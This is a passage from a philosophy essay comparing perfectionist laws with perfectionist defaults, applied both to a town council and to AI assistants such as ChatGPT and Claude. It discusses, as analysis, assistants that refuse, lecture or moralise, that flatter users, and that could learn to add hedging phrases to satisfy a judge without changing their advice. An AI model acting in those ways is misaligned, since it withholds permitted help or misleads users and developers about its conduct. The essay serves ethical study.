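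This null result is good evidence against a large fall in heavy gaming overall, but much weaker evidence about children, because the data did not identify which players were children. If minors held a tenth of the accounts with heavy play and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen by only a tenth, and a rise among adults could have hidden that.

Perfectionists could in any case infer little about adults from success with children. Huang notes that Mill himself thought society should protect children from their own actions. A limit on a 12-year-old's gaming can be justified by her immaturity, but the same limit on her mother would overrule an adult's judgement about how to spend her own evenings.

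Confucian arguments only partly support the gaming limits. Confucians care about self-cultivation, and a child who plays all night may neglect her studies and her family. But the passage about punishment and shame suggests that children will learn to evade a rule imposed from outside, for example by borrowing a grandfather's account. The limits also take a decision away from parents, who might want to play with their children on a Sunday morning. MacIntyre would add that some games are practices with internal goods, while others mostly hand out rewards, like the sweets in his example, and a single time limit applies equally to both.

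### The 2026 rules on human-like AI services

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services apply to adults as well. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, which may differ in detail from the final rules, covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' minds or induce dependence. It also required them to remind users that they were talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily.

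The draft required minors to have a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services and barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users. It also required a human to take over the conversation if any user clearly threatened suicide.

Most of these measures need no Confucian premise, since concern for health, honesty and the safety of children would justify them in any country. The rule against designing a service to replace social interaction comes closest to perfectionism, because it protects human relationships even when a user would rather talk to a machine. Chan and Mang could both support it, since the value of deep relationships is one of their standard examples of a widely accepted judgement. A reminder to take a break also leaves the user free to carry on.

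The ban on simulated relatives is harder to defend. A Confucian could argue that an artificial son makes it easier for the real one to stop visiting. But a widow whose only son has died may find comfort in talking to a simulation of him, and nobody is neglecting her. Mang would not let the state decide her case on grounds of filial piety, though officials could still cite the risk that she will be deceived.

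Under the draft, providers were also to use training data that conformed to "core socialist values" and reflected fine traditional Chinese culture. This conflicts with Chan's moderation because it goes beyond piecemeal judgements about friendship or loneliness. Kim holds that only a state its citizens control democratically may promote Confucian values, however well chosen those values are.

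## The difference between bans, incentives and defaults

A council that has judged the humiliation show worthless could ban it, tax its tickets, subsidise the music school, refuse to lend the producers its hall, play a concert on the town's channel unless viewers select something else, or just publish its opinion. All six measures can rest on the same judgement of worth, but they differ in what a resident has to give up to keep watching the show.

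| Means | What it costs her to disregard it | Is it coercive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A fine or prison | Yes |
| Tax on tickets | The tax, every time she goes | She must pay, but she may still go |
| Subsidy for the school | The cheap lessons she doesn't take | Indirectly, because taxes pay for it |
| Refusal to supply | Whatever it costs to see the show elsewhere | No, unless the council controls every venue |
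| Default | The effort of noticing and changing it | No, if changing it is easy |
| Advice | At most some disapproval | No |

The tax is the hardest to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists penalties on worthless pursuits among the non-coercive measures, next to subsidies and creating new options. That seems too generous, because the state threatens anyone who refuses to pay a ticket tax, though not anyone who watches the show. A tax of £500 a ticket would also, in effect, ban most residents from attending.

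The order in the table is also only rough. Suppose a viewer has to spend half an hour on the phone to change the channel's default, and values her time at £12 an hour. Leaving the default costs her £6, as much as three weeks of a £2 tax on a weekly ticket. If one call is enough, the tax becomes the heavier burden from the fourth week. If the default returns every week and she has to call again, the default is always the heavier burden. A council that wants to be gentle therefore has to consider how much a measure burdens people who disagree with the council, whatever the measure is called.

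### Waldron's charge of manipulation

Waldron's objection that incentives manipulate people applies to the measures between a ban and advice. A resident choosing between the show and a concert might consider how funny the show is, how the producers treat the contestants and what she would get from the music. If the council takes £5 off the concert ticket, it adds a consideration unrelated to these. She may go to save £5 and never ask which was the better way to spend the evening. Waldron added that officials who change her payoffs on purpose also insult her, because they treat her as "incapable of making independent moral decisions on the merits of the case". That part of his complaint is close to Quong's.

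A default could be worse than a subsidy in this respect. The resident can see a price and decide whether £5 is worth an evening of music, but a default may work because she hasn't noticed she has a choice.

Sher replied that every government shapes preferences anyway, so doing it on purpose takes away no further autonomy. For example, if the last bus leaves the town centre at nine, few residents will acquire a taste for evening concerts, even though nobody planned the timetable to influence their tastes.

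He seems right that intention alone makes no difference to how much control a person has. But his reply doesn't show that a council may add new incentives. The reply is most convincing for defaults, because the channel has to show something at eight o'clock, and least convincing for taxes, because the council can always leave a tax at zero. But the council could set even a default without judging worth, by asking residents and showing what most of them choose, drawing lots, or having each household pick a programme when it first switches on.

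The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends Sher's argument. A state that avoids perfectionist measures still tolerates the resulting environment, which may be bad for making decisions. Suppose the producers end each episode on a cliffhanger and start the next automatically. A default that stopped after every episode would give viewers a moment to consider whether they wanted another. The encyclopedia distinguishes measures that protect people's ability to choose, such as this pause, from measures that steer them towards valuable options, such as the concert at eight. Measures that steer people are more open to the charge that they insult them.

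### Who makes the environment

Dworkin's right to ethical independence offers a reply to Sher. On Dworkin's view, an environment that a majority designs to suit its own ideals differs morally from one that millions of people create through their separate choices, even if the results are the same.

In two imaginary towns, a concert ticket costs £5 less than a ticket to the show. The concerts are cheaper in the first town because they are popular and fill the hall, and in the second because the council has judged the show worthless. A resident of either town faces the same prices and has the same reasons to go or stay away, so it is hard to see how she could be less autonomous in one than in the other. Dworkin would say that only the second town wrongs her, because there a majority has used political power to decide which way of living deserves encouragement. His rejoinder concerns who has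 the authority to judge, so it leaves most of Sher's claim about autonomy intact.

One doubt about this argument is that people rarely have equal influence over their environment, even without perfectionist policy. A few broadcasters and advertisers may have far more influence than everyone else, and majorities passed the property and copyright laws that gave it to them. Dworkin could answer that those laws need not rest on any view about how to live, and that an advertiser doesn't claim to act in the viewer's name. This is a good answer about authority, but it would do little to reassure a viewer who wonders how she got her tastes.

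The dispute is then about whether an official's reason for acting can wrong someone whom the action does not otherwise harm. People who think it can will object to the concert default as well as the subsidy, since both rest on the same judgement. Others will look only at effects, such as whether the measure hides alternatives or makes them expensive. Sher is more persuasive about the effects of mild measures, but he has not shown that the council's reason wrongs no one. Using milder means doesn't settle that question, though a policy's benefits can more easily outweigh an insult that costs someone £5 than one that sends her to prison.

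### How strongly do defaults act?

Defaults can greatly affect what people do, so it matters who sets them. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, recounts an experiment on organ donation in which 42 per cent of participants agreed to donate when they had to opt in and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. In another study, 86 per cent of new employees joined a pension plan when it was the default, compared with 50 per cent when it was not.

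Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out and opt-in groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found a clear effect in the opposite direction.

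These figures may exaggerate how far a default moves people from what they would choose if asked. In the organ donation experiment, 79 per cent agreed to donate when they had to choose without a default. Making donation the default raised that share by only three percentage points, while making non-donation the default lowered it by 37.

The averages may also be too high because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (*The effectiveness of nudging*, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. They put the overall effect at 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and the effect of defaults at 0.62. They found signs of publication bias but thought it moderate.

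Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe and reanalysed the data with a method that combines several corrections. The overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They did not report a figure for defaults alone, but the effect of "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The credible interval ran from 0 to 0.43, so the evidence did not settle whether these nudges had an average effect. In *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich* (2022), Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that they had not corrected their 0.43 for publication bias.

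Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog analysis without peer review, points out that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. To fit data in which 91 per cent of the estimates are positive, the models must assume that researchers left many negative results unpublished. Among effects in the intended direction, the same models imply an average of 0.26 to 0.44. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), another group of critics, made an exception for defaults in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

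Later syntheses have not ended the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an overall effect of 0.27. One correction for bias left that figure almost unchanged, and another reduced it to about zero. Structure nudges had the largest estimate, at 0.40, but the synthesis could not show that they outperform other kinds.

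Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their default studies for bias and found that any missing studies were ones with larger effects. They caution that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably do change many choices, but 0.68 may well be too high. A council could not predict the effect of its own default without trying it.

### Why people keep what they are given

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations for why people tend to keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it. And once they think of the default as something they already have, they judge the alternatives by what they would lose, which usually matters more to them than an equal gain.

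Two coders rated how far the default in each study was likely to imply advice, seem like the existing state of affairs, or take effort to change. Defaults had larger effects when they rated higher on either of the first two. Effort made no detectable difference, but it hardly varied between the studies. It does vary in government policy. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

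These explanations also matter morally. A viewer who keeps the concert on because she trusts the council's taste has treated its opinion as a reason, as she might a friend's. If she keeps it on because the menu is confusing, the council has in effect made it harder for her to act on her disagreement. Loss aversion is closer to what worried Waldron, because a concert's already being on is no evidence of its merits. People are also less likely to follow a default when they suspect the motives of whoever set it, so viewers who think the council snobbish might switch to the show out of irritation.

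### A weak default or a strong one

Suppose all sixty viewers prefer the show to the concert, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 2 units. If changing the programme takes 0.1 units of effort, only the three viewers with the weakest preferences will keep the concert. If it takes 1 unit, thirty will. If it requires more than 2, all sixty will keep the concert and nobody will watch the show, although it remains legal.

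Perfectionists who favour defaults because they leave people free face a dilemma. The more a default changes what viewers watch, the more good it promotes, but the less clear it is that they have chosen freely.

The weak default, like a small sin tax, mostly affects people who hardly mind, since the three viewers who stay give up about 0.05 units each, whereas the thirty give up an average of 0.5. It could also reach many people, because three in sixty would be half a million for a broadcaster with ten million viewers. But it may do each of them little good. According to Conti and colleagues, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option, which suggests that a concert default will mainly reach people who were half inclined to listen. They also expect nudges to suit one-time choices better than behaviour people must keep up. That prediction is untested, but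 it is plausible for music lessons, because a child enrolled in the school by default would still have to practise every week.

A strong default does not always threaten freedom, because its strength may come from advice that people are glad to take. The council could test this by telling viewers what the default is and why it chose it, and letting them switch with one button. If most of the thirty then switch, ignorance or effort had kept them there. If they stay, their choice looks much freer, although loss aversion could still explain some of it. Conti and colleagues report that disclosing a nudge does not change how susceptible people are to it, so the council may lose little by being open.

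As a further check, the council could ask some households to choose without a default. If 5 per cent of them pick the concert, but 60 per cent of other households keep it when it comes on by default, the council cannot fairly claim that the second group chose it.

### When a default is not coercive

Although a default threatens nobody, effort can do the work of a penalty, so a council can fairly call its default non-coercive only under certain conditions:

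1. The alternative stays available on the same terms. If viewers who switch to the show get a worse picture or pay a fee, the council has added a tax.
2. Switching takes little effort compared with what is at stake, and the channel keeps the new setting.
3. People know that there is a default, who chose it and how to change it.
4. Leaving it has no other consequences. The council does not, for example, give viewers of the show a lower place in the queue for housing.

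The third condition has some support in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, which lists disclosure of intent among six features that affect whether a default is legitimate. A default that fails a condition is not automatically a ban, but the council should have to justify it as it would an equally burdensome tax. Dworkin would still object to a default that meets all four conditions if the council chose the concert for its worth, because his objection was not only to coercion.

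The second condition has to hold for each person affected, and switching is much harder for some people than for others. Most of the town may be able to change the programme in two seconds, but a housebound man who cannot see well enough to read the menu has no alternative to the concert. The council owes him a simpler control or someone to change the setting for him.

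## Judgements of worth in today's AI systems

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude need defaults for the same reason the town's television channel does. If a user asks what to watch tonight and adds nothing else, the assistant has to suggest something. It might suggest the humiliation show because most people enjoy it, or a concert because the assistant's developer thinks music does people more good. Only the second suggestion would reflect a judgement of worth, but the user sees just the suggestion and can't tell why the assistant made it.

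### Where a judgement can enter

Developers have to choose the text they train a language model on. If they leave out fan forums about game shows as low in quality, the model will have less information about these shows than about Mozart. The gap will be the same even if the developers' only reason is that forums contain more errors, which is not a judgement of worth. A user can supply missing information, for example by pasting an episode guide into the conversation, but only if she knows it is missing.

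As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) outline in *Who's in Charge?*, people usually compare the model's answers next, and developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

What these human raters judge depends on their instructions. Raters told to "choose the answer the user would like best" have to guess a stranger's preference, while raters told to "choose the answer that is better for the user" have to judge what is good for the stranger. Under the second instruction, the developer collects what Dworkin called external preferences, because raters are deciding what other people should get. Users cannot change the instructions and seldom see them.

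The reward model then turns the raters' choices into scores. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is an answer's score. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the answer that suggests the concert. The two scores will differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If the developer trains the assistant hard enough towards the higher score, it will suggest the concert almost every time, including to users whose tastes match those of the other thirty raters. A 70 per cent majority has become something close to a universal default. Whether this is a worth filter depends on what the seventy had in mind, since the scores are the same if they chose what they would enjoy and if they chose what they thought finer. A user can't alter the reward model, but she can usually overcome its effect on a particular answer by asking for a comedy.

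Developers also write down principles for the assistant and train on those. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, built a research version of such a process, using a document they adapted partly from Anthropic's. A model invents dilemmas, writes a marking scheme for each, and then marks its own answers. In one version of the training, the reward for an answer is

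R = (share of the marking scheme satisfied) × (share of the document's sections satisfied)

Their document has eight sections, on safety, ethics and helpfulness. Suppose a developer rewrote one of them to tell the assistant to encourage worthwhile pursuits, and a user asked for a summary of last night's humiliation show. A plain summary might satisfy the whole marking scheme but only seven of the eight sections, for a reward of 0.875. A summary that also recommended a concert would get 1, so training would favour it. If one of four items in the marking scheme penalised unrequested advice, the second answer would get only 0.75, and training would favour the plain summary. A sentence in the document can therefore change the assistant's behaviour even if nobody has rated the show. Users can't edit the document, though it may allow them to change particular behaviours.

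Refusals are easier to notice, but a user can reverse one only if the developer has made it adjustable. Otherwise she has to go elsewhere. Tone is the easiest to change, because a user who finds the assistant prim can tell it to stop, but she has to notice the tone first. If an assistant answers questions about quartets warmly and questions about game shows flatly, she may miss the difference and just come to feel that her interests are a little embarrassing.

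### What the developers' documents ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave. They concede that training is imperfect and that the models will not always match the description. They want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", but also to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and not just their immediate interests.

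| What Anthropic wants the model to do | Main ground |
|---|---|
| Never give serious help to people seeking weapons that could kill many people | Harm to others |
| Respect a user's decision to do something legal but very dangerous | Autonomy |
| Avoid encouraging reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection | The user's endorsement |
| Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Endorsement or worth, depending on what flourishing means |
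| Encourage genuine connection and support personal growth | Mostly worth |
| Decline some requests for distasteful content | Harm to others or worth |

The passage on reliance comes closest to Harsanyi's idea of true preferences. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The model should supply the code unless the person has said they want to improve. But they add a second exception, for cases where the model can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. This second exception goes beyond endorsement if someone could be content with their dependence after thinking it over. De Vita's worry about officials applies here too, because a developer can easily assume that users would, on reflection, want what the developer wants for them.

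The model is to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that it can serve users' well-being without imposing its own idea of the good. Askell and colleagues take this wisdom to condemn flattery and fostering isolation, and to favour honesty, connection and growth. Their approach resembles Joseph Chan's, which relies on piecemeal judgements that most people find convincing. It is mildly perfectionist, since the model would presumably give a recluse who wants no new connections a little encouragement to make some. Askell and colleagues also count paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The rule against moralising isn't neutral either, because in many families and religious traditions correcting someone who hasn't asked is a duty of affection.

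Askell and colleagues return to moralising in their list of an overcautious assistant's faults, which include lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and being condescending about their ability to make informed decisions. They suggest imagining two newspaper reporters, one writing about harm done by AI and the other about preachy AI, and checking whether either would have a story. The test may catch an insulting refusal, but neither reporter would notice an assistant that recommended concerts a little too often.

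The passage on distasteful content gives the model the most room to filter preferences by their worth. Askell and colleagues compare the model to a professional who declines to write racist jokes even if the person asking calls them harmless. Racist jokes are hostile as well as crude, so Harsanyi could exclude them too. But the passage is about requests that conflict with the model's values, so it could also cover jokes for the humiliation show. The only stated limit is that the model should not be excessively restrictive when a request seems legitimate.

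Most other behaviours are adjustable. Users can ask for profanity, for brutal criticism of their work, or, if there are no signs of risk, for sympathy without suggestions of therapy. Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude, can change more, for example by letting the model play a romantic companion. They can also stop users from changing these behaviours, so a user may be unable to reverse a judgement that Anthropic would have let her reverse.

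OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, puts more stress on customisation. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then developers', then users', but users and developers can override most of the guidelines. According to the post, models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. They should also work to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate.

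This rests mainly on autonomy and endorsement, though "best" is ambiguous. Critical feedback to the grass-counter would concern his counting technique if "best" means best by his own standards, but it might extend to whether he should be counting grass at all if it means best for him. Anthropic's text more openly emphasizes what is good for users, but neither company tells its models to discount harmless pastimes, and under either text the grass-counter should get help planning his route.

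### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to allow erotica shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a restriction rests on a judgement of worth. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted boundaries like those for R-rated films. He also promised to help users achieve their long-term goals. The two statements conflict if OpenAI decides which goals people ought to have, but they are consistent if users choose their own. A man who wants to give up pornography could then ask for help with that, and a man content with his tastes could ask for a story.

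The mode was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026), but it never appeared. In late March OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Thubron gives the company's focus on other products as a further reason. Staff had worried about unhealthy attachments and about minors seeing sexual content, while investors saw large risks for a small gain. OpenAI had also trained its earlier models to avoid such conversations, which was a technical obstacle. In September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions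 remained.

Nobody quoted in these reports argued that erotica is worthless. Keeping it from minors is meant to prevent harm, and the investors were thinking about money. The concern about attachment is harder to classify. OpenAI may fear that users will come to regret their dependence, or that attachment to a program is a poor substitute for a relationship even for users who never regret it. The second fear is a judgement of worth, like the one behind China's draft rule against designing AI companions to replace social interaction. Research on how many users become distressed couldn't settle whether a contented user's attachment is worth having.

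The reason ChatGPT refuses to write erotica makes little practical difference to an adult who wants it. ChatGPT has no setting to change, so the refusal is not a default. Askell and colleagues class explicit content as off by default, so someone could turn it on, but only within Anthropic's policies.

OpenAI has been more willing to steer teenagers. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, released in August 2026, whose study support guides them towards a solution instead of supplying it. A teenager or parent can also choose hours when this study mode is on by default. OpenAI has in effect judged that learning is worth more to a student than a finished essay. Anthropic's coder gets the code without a lesson, but the difference is easy to defend, because the coder is an adult and the student's school presumably set the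 essay so that she would learn. Elgan argues that the teen version proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT less harmful for adults and chooses not to. This argument seems fair for features that harm people of any age, but it would not justify making adults study.

### When users ask for a verdict

Judgements can also enter because users ask for them. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then read summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected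 users' privacy.

Severe cases were rare. Conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076 per cent of the total, and the other two types each made up less than that but more than 0.01 per cent. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

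Sharma and colleagues based their account of value judgements on 7,883 moderate or severe cases. If these were all the cases they found, about one conversation in 190 had one. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative and what they should do. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Nearly all these users had asked for a verdict, and few objected to the one they received.

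The figures are less exact than they look. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever the human rating was not "severe". The study also measured potential effects, since the researchers seldom knew what users did afterwards. They found signs that people had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that did not fit the person's values in 0.018 per cent. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, although a person who has adopted someone else's values may never notice.

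Most of the verdicts concerned how people treat each other rather than the worth of a pastime, so the study is better evidence that users accept an assistant's authority than that assistants rank ways of living. Some of the verdicts may have been right. A woman who asks whether her husband's violence is abuse needs a clear answer, and telling her to consult her own values could be cruel. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

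They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them even if it is meant to help. But many users seem to like being given a verdict. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of approving ratings than average. An assistant that declines to give a verdict is then withholding something people want, on the ground that self-direction is better for them. That looks like Raz's liberal perfectionism, with autonomy as the favoured good. Declining can also rest on users' own endorsement in some cases, because approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret. One user said "it wasn't me" after sending a message the assistant had written.

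Sharma and colleagues also tested whether reward models encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Choosing by its scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The model used to judge whether replies were disempowering was unreliable, and sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant to satisfy that judge might get one that added such phrases without changing its advice.

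### What the tests of behaviour measure

Developers have better tests for needless refusals than for moralising. Zhang and colleagues used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Their starting model, Qwen 3.6-27B, wrongly refused 1.2 per cent of the harmless questions. It refused 0.8 per cent after one version of their training and 1.6 per cent after another. These rates amount to three, two and four refusals out of 250 questions, so the differences could easily be chance. The low rates suggest that training on a document adapted from Anthropic's need not make a model much more likely to refuse. But XSTest counts only refusals, so it would not detect an assistant that answered every question and added moral commentary.

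Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, mostly concern facts. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ended on the correct answer after a user challenged it, and their training raised the figure from 84.2 per cent to about 86. A model could do well on such a test and still praise every plan a user mentioned. Research on personal matters is more relevant. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and others, which found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic model. An assistant that never questions what users want can therefore damage their relationships, which most of them value.

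There is less evidence that assistants improve people's lives. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials from 2025, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, of the psychological effects of continued use. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Assistants may still be able to help people flourish, but developers who override a user's request for her long-term good do not yet have much evidence that doing so benefits her.

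None of these tests would reveal a worth filter. A researcher could look for one by giving an assistant pairs of equally harmless requests, such as a joke for a game show and a programme note for a string quartet, and comparing how often it refuses, how much effort it puts in and how often it suggests something else.

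## Whether perfectionist defaults in AI are easier to justify than perfectionist laws

A developer that wants its AI assistant to favour concerts over the humiliation show cannot fine or imprison anyone who disagrees. It may therefore seem to need less justification than a council that pursues the same aim by law. One version of the argument has five premises:

1. A user who rejects the assistant's suggestion pays no penalty.
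2. She can switch to a rival product.
3. No taxpayer has to fund the suggestion.
4. The developer does not claim a right to be obeyed.
5. An assistant has to suggest something when a user asks an open question, so some default is unavoidable.

If all five are true, a perfectionist default in an AI system seems easier to justify than a perfectionist law. How much easier depends on the law, and the case is very strong when the law is a ban on the show. But the town's television channel could also play a concert by default, and viewers who changed the default would face no penalty either. Compared with that policy, the assistant's main advantages are that users can go elsewhere and taxes don't fund it. Its main disadvantage is that nobody elected the developer.

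### Refusing a suggestion, or leaving

A council publishes its by-laws, so residents can find out what they forbid and the penalties for breaking them. But a user who sees only an AI assistant's suggestion may not know that there is a default they could reject.

In *Liberal AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that he thinks can steer people while respecting their freedom of choice. They would make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to leave their future selves worse off. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that all the options might remain available but people would stop wanting to use them, because overriding a system that is usually right "starts to feel like pride".

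Relying on a good adviser is often reasonable, as many people do with their doctors. But a user who never overrides the assistant may lose the habit of judging for herself, which would make her less likely to notice if its advice got worse. Sunstein also allows that a law might require choice engines, in which case the default would be partly the state's.

Switching to a rival product is much easier than leaving a town, but it helps only if the rival has a different default. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, considers a future in which a few institutions build the models that billions of people use. If those institutions train on similar text and hire similar raters, five assistants might all recommend the concert. A user who disliked that default would gain nothing by switching, and would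 lose whatever her old assistant had learned about her.

### Who pays and who decides

Unlike a taxpayer, a subscriber who objects to a default can stop paying for it. But private funding brings commercial motives. Sunstein warned in *Brave New World?* (2024) that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit people's ignorance and biases. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about small-business loans on a platform partly funded by payday lenders. Similarly, an assistant might recommend a concert because the promoter pays a commission, but tell the user that music would do her good.

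Competition probably restrains some perfectionism. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that people will discard an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. Competition does much less to restrain an assistant that flatters users or keeps them watching.

The developer's lack of authority can count for or against perfectionist defaults. A friend who recommends a concert needs no mandate, because nobody has to listen to her. But Laukkonen and colleagues see a "democratic deficit", because a handful of scientists largely decide the character and values of the leading models. Users can't vote out a developer that misjudges their tastes, as residents can with a council.

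Some developers have consulted the public. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which recruited a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec where the public disagreed with it. But it kept the final say and turned down some popular proposals, including one to allow erotica, because of the risks. An adviser may keep the final say in this way, though a government may not.

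Whether a developer needs a mandate therefore depends on how far people treat its assistant as an adviser. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system becomes an authority if it always appears certain. Few of the Claude users who asked for a moral verdict objected to the one they received, which suggests that some already defer to Claude. An assistant could more plausibly be described as only advising if it gave its reasons and admitted doubt.

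The contrast between defaults and laws no longer holds if a state chooses the defaults. China legally requires generative AI and recommendation systems to conform to core socialist values. Kazeev and Phan observe that when governments require models to endorse particular claims, developers must either obey or leave the market. If they obey, the state imposes its judgement of worth on users through a private company's product. Officials could also pressure a developer informally, which the public would find harder to detect than a by-law.

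### The same suggestion, millions of times

More than a billion people use AI assistants each month, so a default set by one developer can affect far more people than one set by a council. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that nudging on this scale threatens to turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". It warns that AI systems could invisibly shape collective opinion and interfere with the decentralised learning by which people discover what is true.

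Repetition could make even a weak influence powerful. Suppose each nightly suggestion of a concert gives a viewer a 1 per cent chance of giving up the humiliation show for good. The chance that he is still watching after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, which is less than 3 per cent. For real viewers the 1 per cent would not stay constant, because someone who has ignored a hundred suggestions will probably ignore the next. But an influence too weak to notice on any one evening could still change a town's habits over time.

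Some evidence suggests that assistants influence people without anyone intending it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and others. Talking about politics with several language models made people of every political orientation more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. The experiment measured stated voting intentions, so it is only indirect evidence about leisure, and it does not show that such effects build up over time.

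A law also applies the same judgement to everyone, so scale alone does not make the assistant worse than a law. The more distinctive worry is that people who used to ask different friends what to watch may all ask one assistant, and so lose some of the variety of influences that Dworkin wanted to protect, even though no majority has voted to take it away.

### Could the default be neutral?

An assistant must have defaults, but its developer can set them without ranking people's pursuits by worth, as the council could for the town's channel. For example, the assistant could ask the user what kind of evening she wants.

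Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a neutral standard, "maximum equal approval", for answering controversial questions. Researchers would survey people on each side of a dispute and ask whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. The assistant should then give the answer with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve of equally.

Suppose a user asks whether the humiliation show is bad for people. One answer wins approval from 80 per cent of the show's fans and 30 per cent of its critics, while another wins approval from 55 per cent of each group. If nine people in ten are fans, 75 per cent of people overall approve of the first answer and only 55 per cent of the second. Stray would still choose the second, because his standard protects a small group as much as a large one.

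His reason is the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, which is close to the neutralist argument from respect. He does not claim that the two sides have equally good arguments. He also does not want an assistant that never changes anyone's mind, since it would have to hide good arguments.

Stray's standard suits questions of opinion better than requests. A fair account of both sides is not much help to a user who wants one programme for tonight. Someone must also decide which positions are significant enough to include. Stray suggests counting those that many people hold or that affect many people, which would probably exclude the grass-counter's view of his own pastime.

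*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate political neutrality, but allows that neutrality of justification may be achievable if one accepts that it rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Neutralists like Larmore can readily accept this, since they already base their view on respect for persons.

### Three ways to answer one request

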